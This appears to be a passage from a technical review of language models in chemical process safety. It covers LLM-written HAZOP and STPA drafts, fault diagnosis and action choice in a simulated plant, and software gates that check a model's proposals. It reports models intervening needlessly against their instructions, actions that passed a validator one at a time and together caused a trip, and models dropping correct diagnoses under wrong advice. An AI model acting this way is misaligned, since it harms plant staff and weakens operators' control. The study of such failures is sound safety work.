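The car results don't provide an error rate for chemical plants. They cover one malfunction, none of the nine models came from Anthropic, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. The reference grades also depend on human judgement, although the two engineers who reviewed each case agreed about 90% of the time before a third settled the differences. The results are still relevant because HAZOP teams often rate the severity and likelihood of each scenario in a similar way when deciding how many protection layers the scenario needs. Sun and colleagues found the same tendency to underrate danger when they showed models pictures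 of laboratories.

A study of factory machinery had a much better result, but it tested a model and an expert together. In *Clever Hans in the Loop?* (Iyenghar, 2025), ChatGPT analysed machinery risks under the standard ISO 12100 while an expert corrected it. In all four cases the final analysis agreed fully with the reference, and the process produced some additional scenarios. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. The result is good evidence for pairing a model with an expert, but it is weak evidence of the model's own ability, because an expert who keeps correcting a draft can bring it into line with the reference however bad the first version was.

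### STPA, and why two runs can disagree

HAZOP starts from physical quantities such as temperature and flow, while Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from how the system is controlled. The analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, then asks how each control action could be unsafe. For example, the controller might fail to close the resin reactor's feed valve, close it when it should stay open, close it too late, or reopen it too soon.

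*Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) reports an early test of ChatGPT. The researchers asked the version available that year 78 hazard analysis questions about a water heater and marked every word of its answers. About 64% of the answers contained something useful, and 59% contained something incorrect. In one, ChatGPT wrote that the inflow valve doesn't affect the temperature of the water leaving the tank, although letting in cold water changes that temperature.

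The quality of the model's output fell as the heater became more complicated. About 11% of the words were incorrect for the simplest version, which had one heater and one thermometer, and about 36% were incorrect for the version with extra valves and a second feedback loop. That model is long obsolete, so the percentages are only of historical interest, but the drop in quality is a good reason to test current models on a whole plant section instead of a single pump.

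Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2025) later tried STPA with ChatGPT on emergency brakes and electricity demand management in *Safety analysis in the era of large language models*. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, compared ChatGPT with Gemini on STPA and on a method for studying how normal variations in work can combine. ChatGPT generally gave fuller answers and kept to the requested format better, but neither model, working alone, reasoned about the system as a whole or followed up on its earlier answers.

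The second failure matters for HAZOP too, because hazards cross from one node to the next. If the model writes in the cooling-water node that one pump serves two reactors, its analysis of the second reactor should be consistent with that. Otherwise the model may list that reactor's cooling as a backup for the first, when the same pump failure would disable both.

In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built an STPA tool and ran it with models from five vendors. The tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions, depending on the system and the model. The lists were hard to compare. The tool's first method matched items by their identifiers and reported total disagreement, because two models had given the same controller different names. Matching by shared words worked better, but still found 43 to 61 percentage points fewer matches than comparing meanings.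 Comparing meanings, however, could wrongly match "valve open" with "valve closed".

Variation between runs can also mislead people who test a tool. In an exploratory run by Tetteh and colleagues, adding safety principles to the prompt seemed to make the tool cover every hazard on their list when it analysed AI tools. When they repeated the test with fixed settings, the improvement disappeared, and the tool raised the most of these hazards when the prompt had no added principles. An engineer who tries two HAZOP prompts once each and keeps the one that produces the longer worksheet could easily be choosing by luck.

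Running the model a second time might help a HAZOP team find more hazards. If two runs each missed 30% of the hazards independently, both would miss only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. Two runs of the same model are unlikely to miss hazards independently, though, because they share the same training and P&ID.

### What a fast draft is worth

A HAZOP takes skilled people one to eight weeks for a typical chemical process, and longer for a plant with more than 200 P&IDs, according to *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence in HAZOP Studies and Reports* (2025). People also get tired, and the thousandth row probably gets less thought than the tenth. *HAZOP Automation/Augmentation with AI*, a presentation hosted by Purdue University, argues for AI help partly on the grounds that human studies overlook scenarios and understate consequences. Morton International's two hazard assessments, which both missed the runaway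 reaction, fit that description.

*Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) describes a workflow from the Technical University of Denmark that writes about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. Liang and Sin couldn't say how many of the rows were right because few industrial HAZOPs are available for comparison, so they compared workflows with each other and asked experts for their opinions.

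Checking the rows takes people much longer than the model takes to write them. If a team of five spends five minutes on each of 200 rows, it needs about 17 hours, or 83 person-hours. At the validity rates that Lee and colleagues measured, between 126 and 162 of those rows would be invalid, and the team would spend most of its time explaining why. The time saved therefore depends mainly on how many rows are valid, and very little on whether the model takes 20 minutes or two hours to write them.

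In *ChemE-as-Code*, Schweidtmann (2026) had AI agents develop a preliminary design for an ammonia plant, including simulations, P&IDs and a HAZOP. The design sessions cost $224 in model usage. The HAZOP has 16 nodes, 67 deviations and 72 scenarios, all marked as "proposed" because no team has met to discuss them. That is barely more than one scenario per deviation, whereas "more temperature" in the resin reactor has at least three causes. The low ratio doesn't prove that anything is missing, but a review team would do well to start by looking for second and third causes.

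Another approach is to give the model less to write. Equinor's *Automated HAZOP from STID and Simulation* describes the Norwegian energy company's software, which simulates equipment failures and attaches the results to the HAZOP rows. The consequence cell is then based on a calculation, such as how far the pressure rises when a valve closes. Human review is still mandatory, and the calculation covers only the failures that a person or the software has listed.

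A model can also suggest questions instead of writing rows. The Chemical Engineer's *AI’s Journey to Becoming the Best Process Safety Engineer in the Room* describes HAZOP.AI, which lists the equipment and chemicals the user has entered, finds related accidents in a database, identifies their causes and suggests questions for the team. The developers split this into small steps and independently checked the accuracy of the results. Elhosary and colleagues reviewed 18 HAZOP programs in 2024 and found that only two used AI. Users of one, SALUS's HAZOP AI, complained of hallucinations and inaccuracy, and the tool did worse on processes that differed from its examples.

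It is safer to have a language model write questions for the team than finished worksheet rows. A question such as "What happens if the stirrer stops?" might waste a minute if the team has already covered it, but it can't put a false safeguard in the worksheet. A tired team may also get more from an unexpected question than from another page of plausible text. Questions save less time than a full draft because the team still has to work out the answers, and they can also leave out a hazard.

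### Why an omission is harder to see than a false row

Omissions are harder for a reviewer to find than false rows. If the draft lists a relief valve on the reactor, the reviewer can look for it on the P&ID. An omission leaves no row to check, so a thorough search for omissions means repeating much of the HAZOP.

In *A Chemical Engineer's Introduction to ChatGPT*, Dee and Faraji (2024) asked GPT-4o for three ways to protect a corroding relief valve on an acid reactor, and whether the plant could put a check valve in front of it. The model suggested a more resistant alloy, a protective coating and a barrier fluid. It also correctly advised against the check valve, which could obstruct the path to the relief valve. But it never mentioned a rupture disc, a thin barrier that keeps corrosive vapour away from the valve and bursts when the pressure gets too high. Plants often use one for this purpose.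 A reviewer who verified every sentence of the answer could still miss the omission.

Checking a draft line by line, even perfectly, improves its accuracy but not its coverage. Suppose a process has 40 real hazard scenarios, and a model writes 30 rows, of which 24 describe real scenarios and 6 are false. A reviewer who deletes all 6 false rows raises the worksheet's accuracy from 80% to 100%, but it covers only 24 of the 40 scenarios, or 60%. The study lists no safeguards for the other 16, and the plant may never build any.

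Some tests of AI tools also fail to measure omissions. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) evaluates a tool by how many of its generated items an engineer accepts as valid. A tool that lists only the ten most obvious hazards could score 100%. To measure omissions, testers need a list of hazards from people who haven't seen the model's output, and even that list will include only the hazards those people thought of. A polished draft may also make reviewers less likely to look for what is missing.

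Long lists produced in one go are especially hard to review, according to Fraunhofer IIS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification*, which recommends dividing the work into steps with checkpoints. An engineer might approve the list of equipment first, then the deviations, then the causes. If the model leaves out a stirrer, the engineer has to notice one missing item on a short list, whereas in a finished worksheet the same omission could mean a dozen missing rows scattered over 50 pages.

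Tetteh and colleagues use software to make some omissions visible. For every control action, their tool creates a separate slot for each of the four ways it could be unsafe. The model has to fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't skip "closes the feed valve too late" without leaving a gap. A HAZOP tool could do the same with every combination of node, guide word and quantity. However, the tool creates the slots from a list of controllers and actions that the model writes freely. If the model leaves the stirrer off that list, the software creates no slots for it, and the finished study will have no empty slot to reveal the omission.

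## What happens when language models diagnose plant faults and choose the response

A HAZOP team can spend weeks on a worksheet, but when a running plant drifts towards a trip, someone has to find the cause and respond within minutes or hours. Two 2026 studies tested language models on this work, using the same simulated plant. In one, the models chose the response and the simulation carried it out. In the other, the models only named the fault, with and without advice from a specialist diagnostic program.

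### A language model in the operator's seat

*Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) uses the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulation based on a real industrial process. Researchers have used the simulation since 1993 to test control and fault diagnosis. The simulated plant has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper (a column that removes leftover reactants from the liquid product). It shuts down automatically if the reactor reaches a pressure of 3,000 kPa or a temperature of 175 °C, or if any of three vessels gets too full or too empty.

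Alhazmi, who works for the chemical company SABIC, gave the models a written summary of the plant instead of raw readings. It listed the active alarms, the trends over the past four hours, valves that had reached the end of their travel and instruments that contradicted each other. It also estimated the time left before each trip:

time to limit = distance to the limit / rate of change

If the pressure is 2,900 kPa and rising by 25 kPa an hour, the plant has four hours before it reaches 3,000 kPa. The model received a new summary when an alarm sounded and otherwise every two hours, up to 12 times in a 48-hour episode.

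Each time, the model had to pick one diagnosis from a list of twelve and one action. It could:

- change one of nine control targets, such as the liquid level in the reactor
- switch on one of two extra control functions, which correct the mix of reactants or cut production as a limit approaches
- start one of four prepared procedures, such as a 25% production cut
- do nothing
- shut the plant down in an orderly way

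The model could not move a valve directly. Before choosing, it could try an action in a simulation of the plant, although the simulation had no information about the real disturbance. A validator, software that accepts or rejects a model's proposal, then checked the action's size and timing. For new control targets and extra control functions, the validator also simulated the next six hours. It rejected any action predicted to cause a trip that doing nothing would avoid, and the model could then revise its proposal once.

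Alhazmi wrote 13 scenarios. In five, the plant's basic control system could handle the disturbance, so the right response was to do nothing. In another five, basic control always ended in a trip. The last three were changes of product grade that basic control could not follow. Each scenario ran three times with different measurement noise, giving 39 episodes for each model.

The three baselines for comparison with the models were basic control alone, full conventional control with both extra functions switched on from the start, and a fixed table of rules such as "cut production if the pressure is critical". The table worked from the same summary as the models and had the same actions available.

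### Three trips in 156 episodes

| Who ran the plant | Trips in 39 episodes | Episodes in which it named the right cause at some point |
|---|---|---|
| Basic control | 15 | – |
| Full conventional control | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high reasoning effort (main model) | 0 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low reasoning effort | 1 | 32 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 29 |

The models did far better than basic control. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the cheapest at about 7 cents an episode, did as well as Sonnet 5 at high effort, the most expensive at $2.32. Alhazmi argues that these results contradict the view that language models are too erratic to trust in or above a safety-critical control loop.

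Full conventional control also had no trips, and it kept production higher than Sonnet 5 did. In the 15 episodes where basic control tripped, Sonnet 5 fed one reactant about 19% more slowly than full conventional control did. That kept the pressure slightly further from its limit, but a plant that already had full conventional control would have lost output without becoming safer if it had used Sonnet 5 instead.

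The table of rules also kept the plant within its limits just as well as Sonnet 5 did because, as Alhazmi acknowledges, switching on the extra functions was enough to solve every scenario in which basic control tripped. The rules identified the right cause in only 2 of those 15 episodes, while Sonnet 5 identified it in all 15. The language model therefore improved the diagnosis, but the experiment gives no example of an emergency that only a language model could have handled.

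Zero trips in 39 episodes is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if the episodes were independent, the result would be consistent with a true trip rate of up to about 9%. They are not fully independent, because the three runs of each scenario differ only in measurement noise.

### Diagnoses that change

The diagnosis counts in the table are generous because a model got credit if any of its answers in an episode was right, and it could give up to 12 answers from a list of 12 causes. Sonnet 5 at high effort named the right cause at some point in 33 of 39 episodes, but its first answer was right in only 10 and its last answer in 26. It seems to have found the right cause and then dropped it in about seven episodes.

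An operator who consulted the model only at the first alarm and acted on its answer would have had the right cause about one time in four. Early answers are bound to be worse because a disturbance takes time to show up in the measurements. An assistant should revise its diagnosis as evidence arrives, but the operator needs to know that the first diagnosis is provisional, and the screen should show when it has changed.

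How well the model responded also depended on what the summary contained. The summary first gave the target and measured product grades side by side, but not the difference between them. When the plant had to change to a lower grade and nothing else was wrong, Sonnet 5 took no action in any of the three episodes, and the grade settled 13.6 percentage points from its target. After Alhazmi added the difference to the summary, the model corrected the grade in all nine grade-change episodes, with an average error of 0.3 points. The model already had both numbers when it failed to act, so checking that a summary contains the necessary data is not enough to show that the model will use them.

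### How acceptable actions added up to a shutdown

One of GLM-5.2's two trips began with a random change in feed composition, which basic control could handle alone. The reactor pressure was normal and nothing was approaching a limit, but GLM-5.2 diagnosed several simultaneous faults.

It then switched on the function that cuts production near a limit, cut production, switched on the function that corrects the reactant mix, and moved several control targets. The validator approved each action. Together, the actions upset the balance between the liquid flowing into and out of the vessels, and the stripper slowly drained. After 16.5 hours, the stripper's liquid level was so low that the plant tripped.

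The validator judged one action at a time over six hours. Suppose a vessel is 50% full, and a model proposes a change that will eventually lower the level by 20 percentage points. The validator predicts a safe level of 30% and approves the change. Some hours later, it approves another 20-point reduction, from 30% to 10%. A third would empty the vessel, and the validator might reject it, but by then even a small simulation error could cause a trip. Each check starts from the state left by earlier actions, so the validator never tests whether the plant would have been better off if the model had never intervened.

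The stripper's liquid level also caused the other two trips. Sonnet 5 at low effort diagnosed a sticking valve, but the fault was an imbalance in the reactants. It kept adjusting control targets until the stripper overfilled after 11.6 hours. At high effort, in the same scenario with the same noise, it found the imbalance and kept the plant running. More reasoning may well have helped, but this is a single pair of runs, and the model's answers can vary between runs. In the third trip, GLM-5.2 correctly identified a composition problem and switched on the right function. It then changed its diagnosis to a loss of feed that had not happened, and its new adjustments overfilled the stripper.

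Alhazmi's accounts of what the validator did in these episodes are not quite consistent. In one version of the paper, Alhazmi writes that the validator rejected nothing in the three episodes with trips, but elsewhere reports two vetoes in an episode with a trip. In another version, Alhazmi writes only that no trip involved an action the validator had rejected, which is compatible with the two vetoes. The safest reading is that the validator blocked two proposals in one of the three episodes, approved every action that took effect in all three, and prevented none of the trips.

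No model chose an orderly shutdown, even in the episodes that ended in a trip. The study's main score counts an orderly shutdown as a failure, just like a trip, and the instructions required the models to verify that a shutdown was necessary before ordering one. This scoring resembles that of the benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know". A plant that tests a model for its own control room should score a timely shutdown much higher than a trip.

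### What happened without the validator

Alhazmi also repeated the 39 episodes with part or all of the validator removed, using only Sonnet 5 at high effort. There were no trips without the six-hour simulation check, and none without any validator. Alhazmi concludes that the good decisions were the model's own and did not come from the validator rejecting bad proposals until a good one got through.

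That conclusion is reasonable for Sonnet 5, but the test is weak evidence on whether a plant needs a validator. In the original 39 episodes, the validator had rejected only three of Sonnet 5's proposals, all at or barely beyond the permitted limits, and the simulation check had rejected none. The simple checks rejected 27 proposals from GLM-5.2, which also had two of the three trips, so removing the validator from GLM-5.2 would have been a much more informative test. The short list of permitted actions also stayed in place, so the model could not open or close a valve even without the validator.

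### Needless intervention

Across the four model set-ups, 60 episodes needed no intervention. The models intervened in about two-thirds of them (42 in one version of the paper, 40 in another), although their instructions were to show restraint with disturbances that correct themselves.

Only one of these interventions caused a trip, so Alhazmi describes unnecessary action as usually inconsequential. In a real plant, however, small disturbances that correct themselves are far more common than emergencies. If a plant had 100 of them a year, one trip in 60 would mean one or two needless shutdowns a year. Because this rate is based on a single trip, the true figure could be several times higher or close to zero. But it shows why a test should include many uneventful hours as well as dramatic faults. Even harmless interventions take operators' attention and make it harder to tell which changes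 in the plant come from the fault and which from the model.

Language models also tend to act too readily outside chemical plants. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of computer tasks. In each pair, the right choice was to act in one task and hold back in the other. On average, the models were 21 percentage points better at acting than at holding back. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. In a tutoring experiment, *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) found that language models stepped in more often and much earlier than people did. The models became more selective when given the full context, so better information may reduce needless intervention in plants too.

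How often a model must decide probably matters too. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, had DeepSeek-V4-Flash set the purity targets of a simulated distillation column every five minutes. When the column had to reach new targets under unusual conditions, the model built up at most about 36% as much error as a conventional predictive controller. When it had to hold the column steady against a disturbance, it built up about 10 times as much error as the controller, with a confidence interval extending to 16 times. The same model had no trips in Alhazmi's study, where it acted less than twice per 48-hour episode on average. The two studies used different plants and scoring, so decision frequency can't be the whole explanation. Rosenthal advises leaving routine steadying to conventional control and using a language model only when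 the plant needs a new plan.

### When a language model receives a specialist's diagnosis

A plant that may not want a language model to choose actions could still use one only to help with diagnosis. The model would combine the output of a conventional diagnostic program with alarms, maintenance records and operators' notes, then tell the operator what is probably wrong. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, tested whether adding a language model this way makes the diagnosis better or worse.

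Kim used 150 runs of the Tennessee Eastman process, 25 of normal operation and 25 of each of five faults. Seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, received a numerical summary of each run and chose which of the six conditions it showed. They then answered the same question again, which showed how often their answers changed when the input did not. The third time, the question included one extra line giving the diagnosis of a statistical classifier that Kim had trained on 300 other runs.

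On average, the models alone were right 64.67% of the time, and the specialist alone 83.33%. With the specialist's advice, the models improved to 77.43%, but an operator who relied on the specialist alone would have been right more often. The gap of 5.9 percentage points between the specialist and the advised models has a 95% interval from 0.7 to 12.0, so it is probably real but could be small.

The two sources often made different mistakes. Choosing the right answer whenever either source had it would have scored 92.76%. This is an upper limit that no method can count on reaching, since nobody knows in advance which source is right, but it shows how much choosing well could have improved the score.

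Kim distinguishes two ways a model can choose badly. In a missed correction, the model is wrong and stays wrong after seeing the specialist's correct answer. This happened in 140 of 295 opportunities. In a harmful acceptance, the model gives up its correct answer after seeing the specialist's wrong one. This happened in 15 of 99 opportunities. By Kim's counts, compared with accepting the specialist's answer every time, the models corrected 87 of the specialist's errors but introduced 149 new ones across all 1,050 answers.

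The average hides large differences between models. The table uses Kim's published rates to work out the counts and some of the scores.

| Model | Right alone | Right with advice | Specialist's corrections accepted | Own right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83% | 83% | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77% | 82% | 9 of 25 | 15 of 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 63% | 75% | 22 of 46 | 13 of 15 |
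| Qwen 3.8 | 62% | 68% | 9 of 47 | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61% | 78% | 29 of 46 | 8 of 12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 55% | 72% | 30 of 58 | 15 of 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53% | 84% | 56 of 58 | 3 of 12 |

Claude Opus 5.5 was as accurate as the specialist but never accepted a correction. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted almost everything, including most of the specialist's mistakes. Claude Sonnet 5's 84% is the highest score in the table, but the specialist alone got only one fewer run right, so the plant would have paid for a language model that mostly repeated the specialist's answers.

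Changing the instructions reduced one kind of error but increased another. When Kim told the models to weigh both sources and not to defer automatically to either, harmful acceptances fell from 15 to 6 but missed corrections rose from 140 to 161. When Kim also reminded the models of their own earlier answer, harmful acceptances fell to zero, missed corrections rose to 215, and accuracy dropped to 72.2%. A plant that warns its model not to trust other software too much could therefore get worse diagnoses. Kim also tested more reasoning effort on four models, which raised their accuracy by 5.2 points without advice but by only 2.2 points with it.

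Kim presented the advice under a heading that described it as "not itself physical evidence", which may have contributed to the problem by leading the models to discount it. Kim also chose the specialist partly because it made enough mistakes for the experiment to be informative. A better specialist would leave a language model fewer mistakes to correct.

### False alarms change the ranking

The specialist reported a fault in 14 of the 25 normal runs, a serious weakness that its overall score does not show. The models made this error in only 8 of 175 answers on their own and in 17 of 175 with the specialist's advice. In 14 of the 15 harmful acceptances, a model had correctly said that nothing was wrong and then adopted the specialist's false alarm.

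Only a sixth of Kim's runs were normal, whereas a real plant runs normally most of the time. Splitting Kim's results into normal runs and faults shows how much this matters:

| Source | Right on normal runs | Right on faults | Average if half the runs were normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist alone | 44% | 91% | 68% |
| Models alone | 95% | 59% | 77% |
| Models with the specialist's advice | 90% | 75% | 83% |

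The combination overtakes the specialist once normal runs make up more than about a quarter of the total, and it is well ahead when they make up half. This doesn't overturn Kim's finding that the models chose badly between the two sources, and engineers would normally adjust a program that raised so many false alarms. But it means that a plant can't decide whether to add a language model from overall accuracy alone. It also needs to know how often each source misses real faults and raises false alarms.

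Kim's and Alhazmi's models had different tasks, so these results do not necessarily conflict. Kim's models were good at recognising normal operation, but their normal runs contained no disturbance. Alhazmi's models intervened when they should not have, in scenarios where something had changed and the models had to recognise that the basic control system could deal with it.

Wrong advice from a person can mislead a model too. Kim gave three models data from a real semiconductor-etching machine, with a note saying that the process engineer suspected a particular fault. When the suspicion was false, the models abandoned 6 of 23 correct diagnoses. Asking the same question twice without the note had not changed those diagnoses. The sample was small, at 20 silicon wafers. Operators naturally include their own theory when they ask for help, but it would be safer to ask the model for a diagnosis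 before telling it what anyone suspects.

Better evidence gave the models some protection against wrong advice. For one set of machine bearings, Kim added the vibration frequencies that each type of damage should produce. In cases the models could diagnose correctly with or without these frequencies, adding them cut the share of answers changed by wrong advice from 34% to 10%, after allowing for random changes. On another set of bearings, the added information almost eliminated missed faults but raised false alarms from 26% to 88%. Grouping the Tennessee Eastman measurements by plant section, which added no physical information, made no clear difference.

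### A wrong diagnosis, a wrong action and a needless action

A wrong diagnosis does not always lead to a bad outcome, because the same action can be right for several faults. Cutting production, for example, helps with many causes of rising pressure. Sonnet 5 at high effort began with the wrong diagnosis in 29 of 39 episodes and never tripped the plant. A wrong diagnosis is more dangerous when it leads to a remedy that fits only the supposed fault, or when it lets the real fault get worse, as in the episode with the sticking valve. It can also do harm after the emergency, if maintenance staff replace a healthy valve and restart the plant with the original fault still present.

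A correct diagnosis can still lead to a wrong action. Suppose a model correctly diagnoses a stopped stirrer in the resin reactor and advises the operator to restart it. If unreacted liquid has built up in the vessel, sudden mixing could make it all react at once. An operator who checks the diagnosis will find it correct and may trust the advice more as a result, so the action needs its own check against the present state of the reactor. A wrong action can also shorten the time available for a rescue. In *OperAItor*, an agent mistakenly changed a control target during a leak, and the trip came at about 23 minutes instead of about 46.

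A model can correctly observe that something has changed and still propose a needless action. The error is in deciding that the plant needs intervention, so neither confirming the disturbance nor checking that the action is within limits will reveal it. The reviewer has to compare the proposal with a forecast of what will happen if nobody acts. The models intervened too often even though Alhazmi's summary included such a forecast, so the reviewer should look at the forecast first.

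A single accuracy figure combines these errors. A test of a diagnostic assistant should record separately whether the diagnosis was right, whether the action suited the actual state of the plant, and whether the plant needed any action.

### How a simulated plant is easier than a real one

None of Alhazmi's scenarios added a sensor fault, so the models worked with instruments that were noisy but otherwise reliable. In a real plant, a level gauge can stick, and a model that relies on it may drain a vessel that needs filling. The plant description came directly from the simulation's settings, so it had no errors from outdated drawings or unrecorded changes.

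The scenarios were also designed to be solvable. Alhazmi kept a dangerous disturbance in the test only if full conventional control could recover from it every time, and the model's list of actions already included the functions needed for recovery. A real emergency may have no prepared remedy, or may need someone to close a valve by hand. Alhazmi acknowledges that such situations would be a harder test.

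The forecasts were probably also better than they would be at a real plant, because the simulation used to check each action modeled the same simulated plant and lacked only the disturbance. Even so, Alhazmi notes that it sometimes predicted that an action was safe when that action later contributed to a trip. A digital twin, which is a simulation of a particular real plant, will also have errors from worn pumps, fouled pipes and anything else that has changed since engineers last adjusted it. *ADMITBench* (2026), a set of test cases for industrial advisory systems, lists validated plant models among the requirements for any real deployment, along with a safety review of the site and operator training.

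Alhazmi's simulation also put less time pressure on the model than a real plant can. It applied each accepted action after a fixed three-minute delay, however long the model took to answer. In the dangerous scenario Alhazmi describes in most detail, the alarm sounded at 2.9 hours and basic control did not trip the plant until about six hours, which left roughly three hours to respond. An operator may have only a few minutes during an alarm flood, and a slow answer or a lost network connection could use them up.

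Alhazmi compared the models with other software but not with human operators, so the results can't show whether a model would do better or worse than an operator. Ung (2025) built an open simulator based on the same process to study how operators perform during alarm floods when an AI diagnosis may be wrong.

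## Automatic checks on a model's explanations and proposed actions

Software can reject some of a language model's mistakes before an operator sees them. Each check covers only the mistakes its designers anticipated, so checking is easiest when the model has little to decide.

### Leaving only the wording to the model

Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, used conventional statistical detectors, not the language model, to diagnose why a reading has moved away from its expected value. The process may have changed, the instrument may be failing, or something may have corrupted the number on its way to the control room. The detectors select one of these causes or return "undetermined". The language model receives their decision and the evidence for it, and writes two or three sentences for the operator.

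Software then applies six rules. The explanation must:

- have the required format
- name the cause that the detectors chose
- contain only numbers that appear in the evidence, allowing for rounding
- recommend a follow-up check from a list approved for that cause
- not assert any other cause
- be no longer than 80 words

If the explanation breaks a rule, or the model fails to answer, the operator gets a standard text filled in from the evidence. In tests with a failing model server, this took at most 10.3 seconds.

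Suppose the resin reactor's temperature reading jumps from 80 °C to 92 °C in one second. The detectors classify this as an instrument fault, because the mixture cannot heat up that fast. An explanation would fail if it gave the reading as 97 °C, a number that is not in the evidence, or if it recommended a check meant for a real process change.

Klymenko tested the system on 260 simulated incidents with four models that ran on a local computer. One model ran through two software frameworks, so there were five configurations and 1,300 explanations. Of these, 1,296 passed, and the other four failed because they lacked a closing bracket. The rules caught no false causes or invented numbers in this test, but they would block both if the plant switched to a model that follows instructions less reliably.

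The detectors found the right cause in 90.0% of the incidents. When the models had to find the cause themselves from the same evidence, they were right in 47% to 59%. From the raw readings, they were right in 5% to 41%, and two of them named the instrument as the cause almost every time. All four models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so a leading model might do much better. Klymenko also designed both the detectors and the simulated faults, which favoured the detectors.

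Letting these models overrule the detectors would have made the diagnoses worse. The best model corrected 9 of the detectors' 26 wrong decisions, but it disagreed with 89 of their 234 correct ones.

An explanation can pass all six rules and still be misleading. Klymenko rated 50 accepted explanations and found 46 faithful to the evidence. Three of the others described growing noise in a signal as a constant error. Two explanations that Klymenko did not count as unfaithful said a sensor had been stuck for 40 seconds, but 40 seconds was how long the detectors had taken to decide. The number was in the evidence, so the rule accepted it.

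### Accurate explanations of a wrong diagnosis

In all 26 incidents where the detectors were wrong, the models' accepted explanations repeated the wrong cause, as the rules required. Klymenko (2026), in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, had already proved that some of these errors are unavoidable with a single instrument. Each reading is a sum:

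reading = true value + instrument error + noise

A temperature reading that climbs by 0.1 °C a minute looks the same whether the true temperature or the instrument error is rising. As long as the process could plausibly change that fast, software that has only this instrument's readings can do no better than chance at telling which is rising.

The detectors' results were consistent with the proof. Using one instrument, they detected 207 cases of slow sensor drift but attributed only 2 to the instrument and 176 to the process. With a second instrument that measured how fast the process was changing, they correctly attributed 198 of 213 cases to the first instrument. Software can add up the measured changes to calculate how far the temperature should have moved, and if the thermometer's reading has moved further, the thermometer is wrong.

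The detectors performed worse on real signals than on simulated ones. When Klymenko inserted faults into recordings from a water-circulation rig, the detectors caught 80.8% of them and identified the right cause for 84.5% of those. On simulated signals, the figures were 96.3% and 91.2%. False alarms rose from 0.22 an hour on simulated signals to 3.6 on the recordings.

In the resin reactor, a thermometer that slowly drifts low could lead the model to explain clearly that the reactor is cooling, quote the readings accurately and propose an approved follow-up check. An operator who responded by warming the reactor would bring the mixture closer to decomposition. A plant should fit a second instrument before using such explanations for a safety-critical temperature.

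### The ADMIT gates

A proposed action needs more checks than an explanation. Some of the easiest to run compare the action with the plant's drawings. In *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control*, Schall (2026) used software to check that the equipment named in a proposal exists, that the control system can operate it, and that the proposal fits the position a valve takes when it fails. The software also checked what the action would affect downstream and had a list of forbidden actions for each scenario.

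Language models proposed unsafe actions in 10% to 70% of runs, and the software caught every invalid proposal of the kinds it covered. It also caught all the invalid proposals among 43 that Schall wrote to test it. A harmful action that uses real equipment and isn't on the forbidden list could still pass.

*ADMITBench* implements ADMIT (Admissible Decisions for Machine Interventions), a framework developed by researchers at Imperial College London and the company Refiant. The model must submit each proposal as a record that includes the action, the diagnosis, the evidence, the checks already made and a way to reverse the action. Software compares the record with a plant profile, a set of files that describe the plant's equipment, hazards, procedures and permitted actions.

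The record must pass five gates, which cover the record itself, the evidence, the hazard, authority and procedure, and the predicted consequence. Only then does it get a score:

score = 0.15 × evidence + 0.15 × hazard + 0.20 × authority and procedure + 0.30 × consequence + 0.20 × usefulness

Suppose a proposal is perfect except that the model has no authority to make it. An ordinary weighted average would give it 0.80, which might beat a permitted action that is slightly less useful. ADMIT gives it no score, so it cannot enter the ranking. This is sensible because the gates test different things. Even with good evidence of a fault, the model may lack permission to open a valve, and opening it could cause harm even if permitted.

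The authority gate depends on how much power the plant has given the model. ADMIT has three levels:

- **Advisory:** the model may explain, set priorities, recommend checks and suggest that someone more senior takes over, but it may not issue instructions to manipulate the plant.
- **Supervised:** the model may propose limited corrective actions for a person to approve.
- **Constrained autonomous:** the model may propose actions from a fixed list and within set operating limits. The definition does not require a person to approve each one.

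The plant can lower the model's level of authority during an emergency or when instruments become unreliable, but an explanation from the model that the situation requires more authority cannot raise it. If the plant profile calls for it, a model can also pass the check by proposing to verify a reading, hold the plant steady or escalate to a person.

### One cooling fault at every gate

Suppose the resin reactor normally runs at 80 °C and trips at 105 °C. The flow of cooling water has halved, and the temperature is 90 °C and rising by 0.5 °C a minute. A model with supervised authority diagnoses a blocked cooling line and proposes to halve the feed rate.

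| Gate | What the software checks | Why this proposal passes | A version that would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record (T0) | The record is complete and refers to things in the plant profile | It names the feed controller, the new rate and how to undo the change | It names a controller that doesn't exist |
| Evidence (T1) | The evidence exists, is current and supports the action | It cites live readings of temperature and cooling flow | It cites only the model's own diagnosis |
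| Hazard (T2) | The record addresses the hazard that matters | It names a runaway reaction | It names only poor product quality |
| Authority and procedure (T3) | The model may propose this action now and has followed the required steps | Feed cuts are on the supervised list, and the record shows that the stirrer is running | It skips the stirrer check |
| Consequence (T4) | A simulation predicts no unacceptable result | The temperature peaks at 99 °C | It keeps the feed rate and asks for more cooling water, which the blocked line can't deliver |

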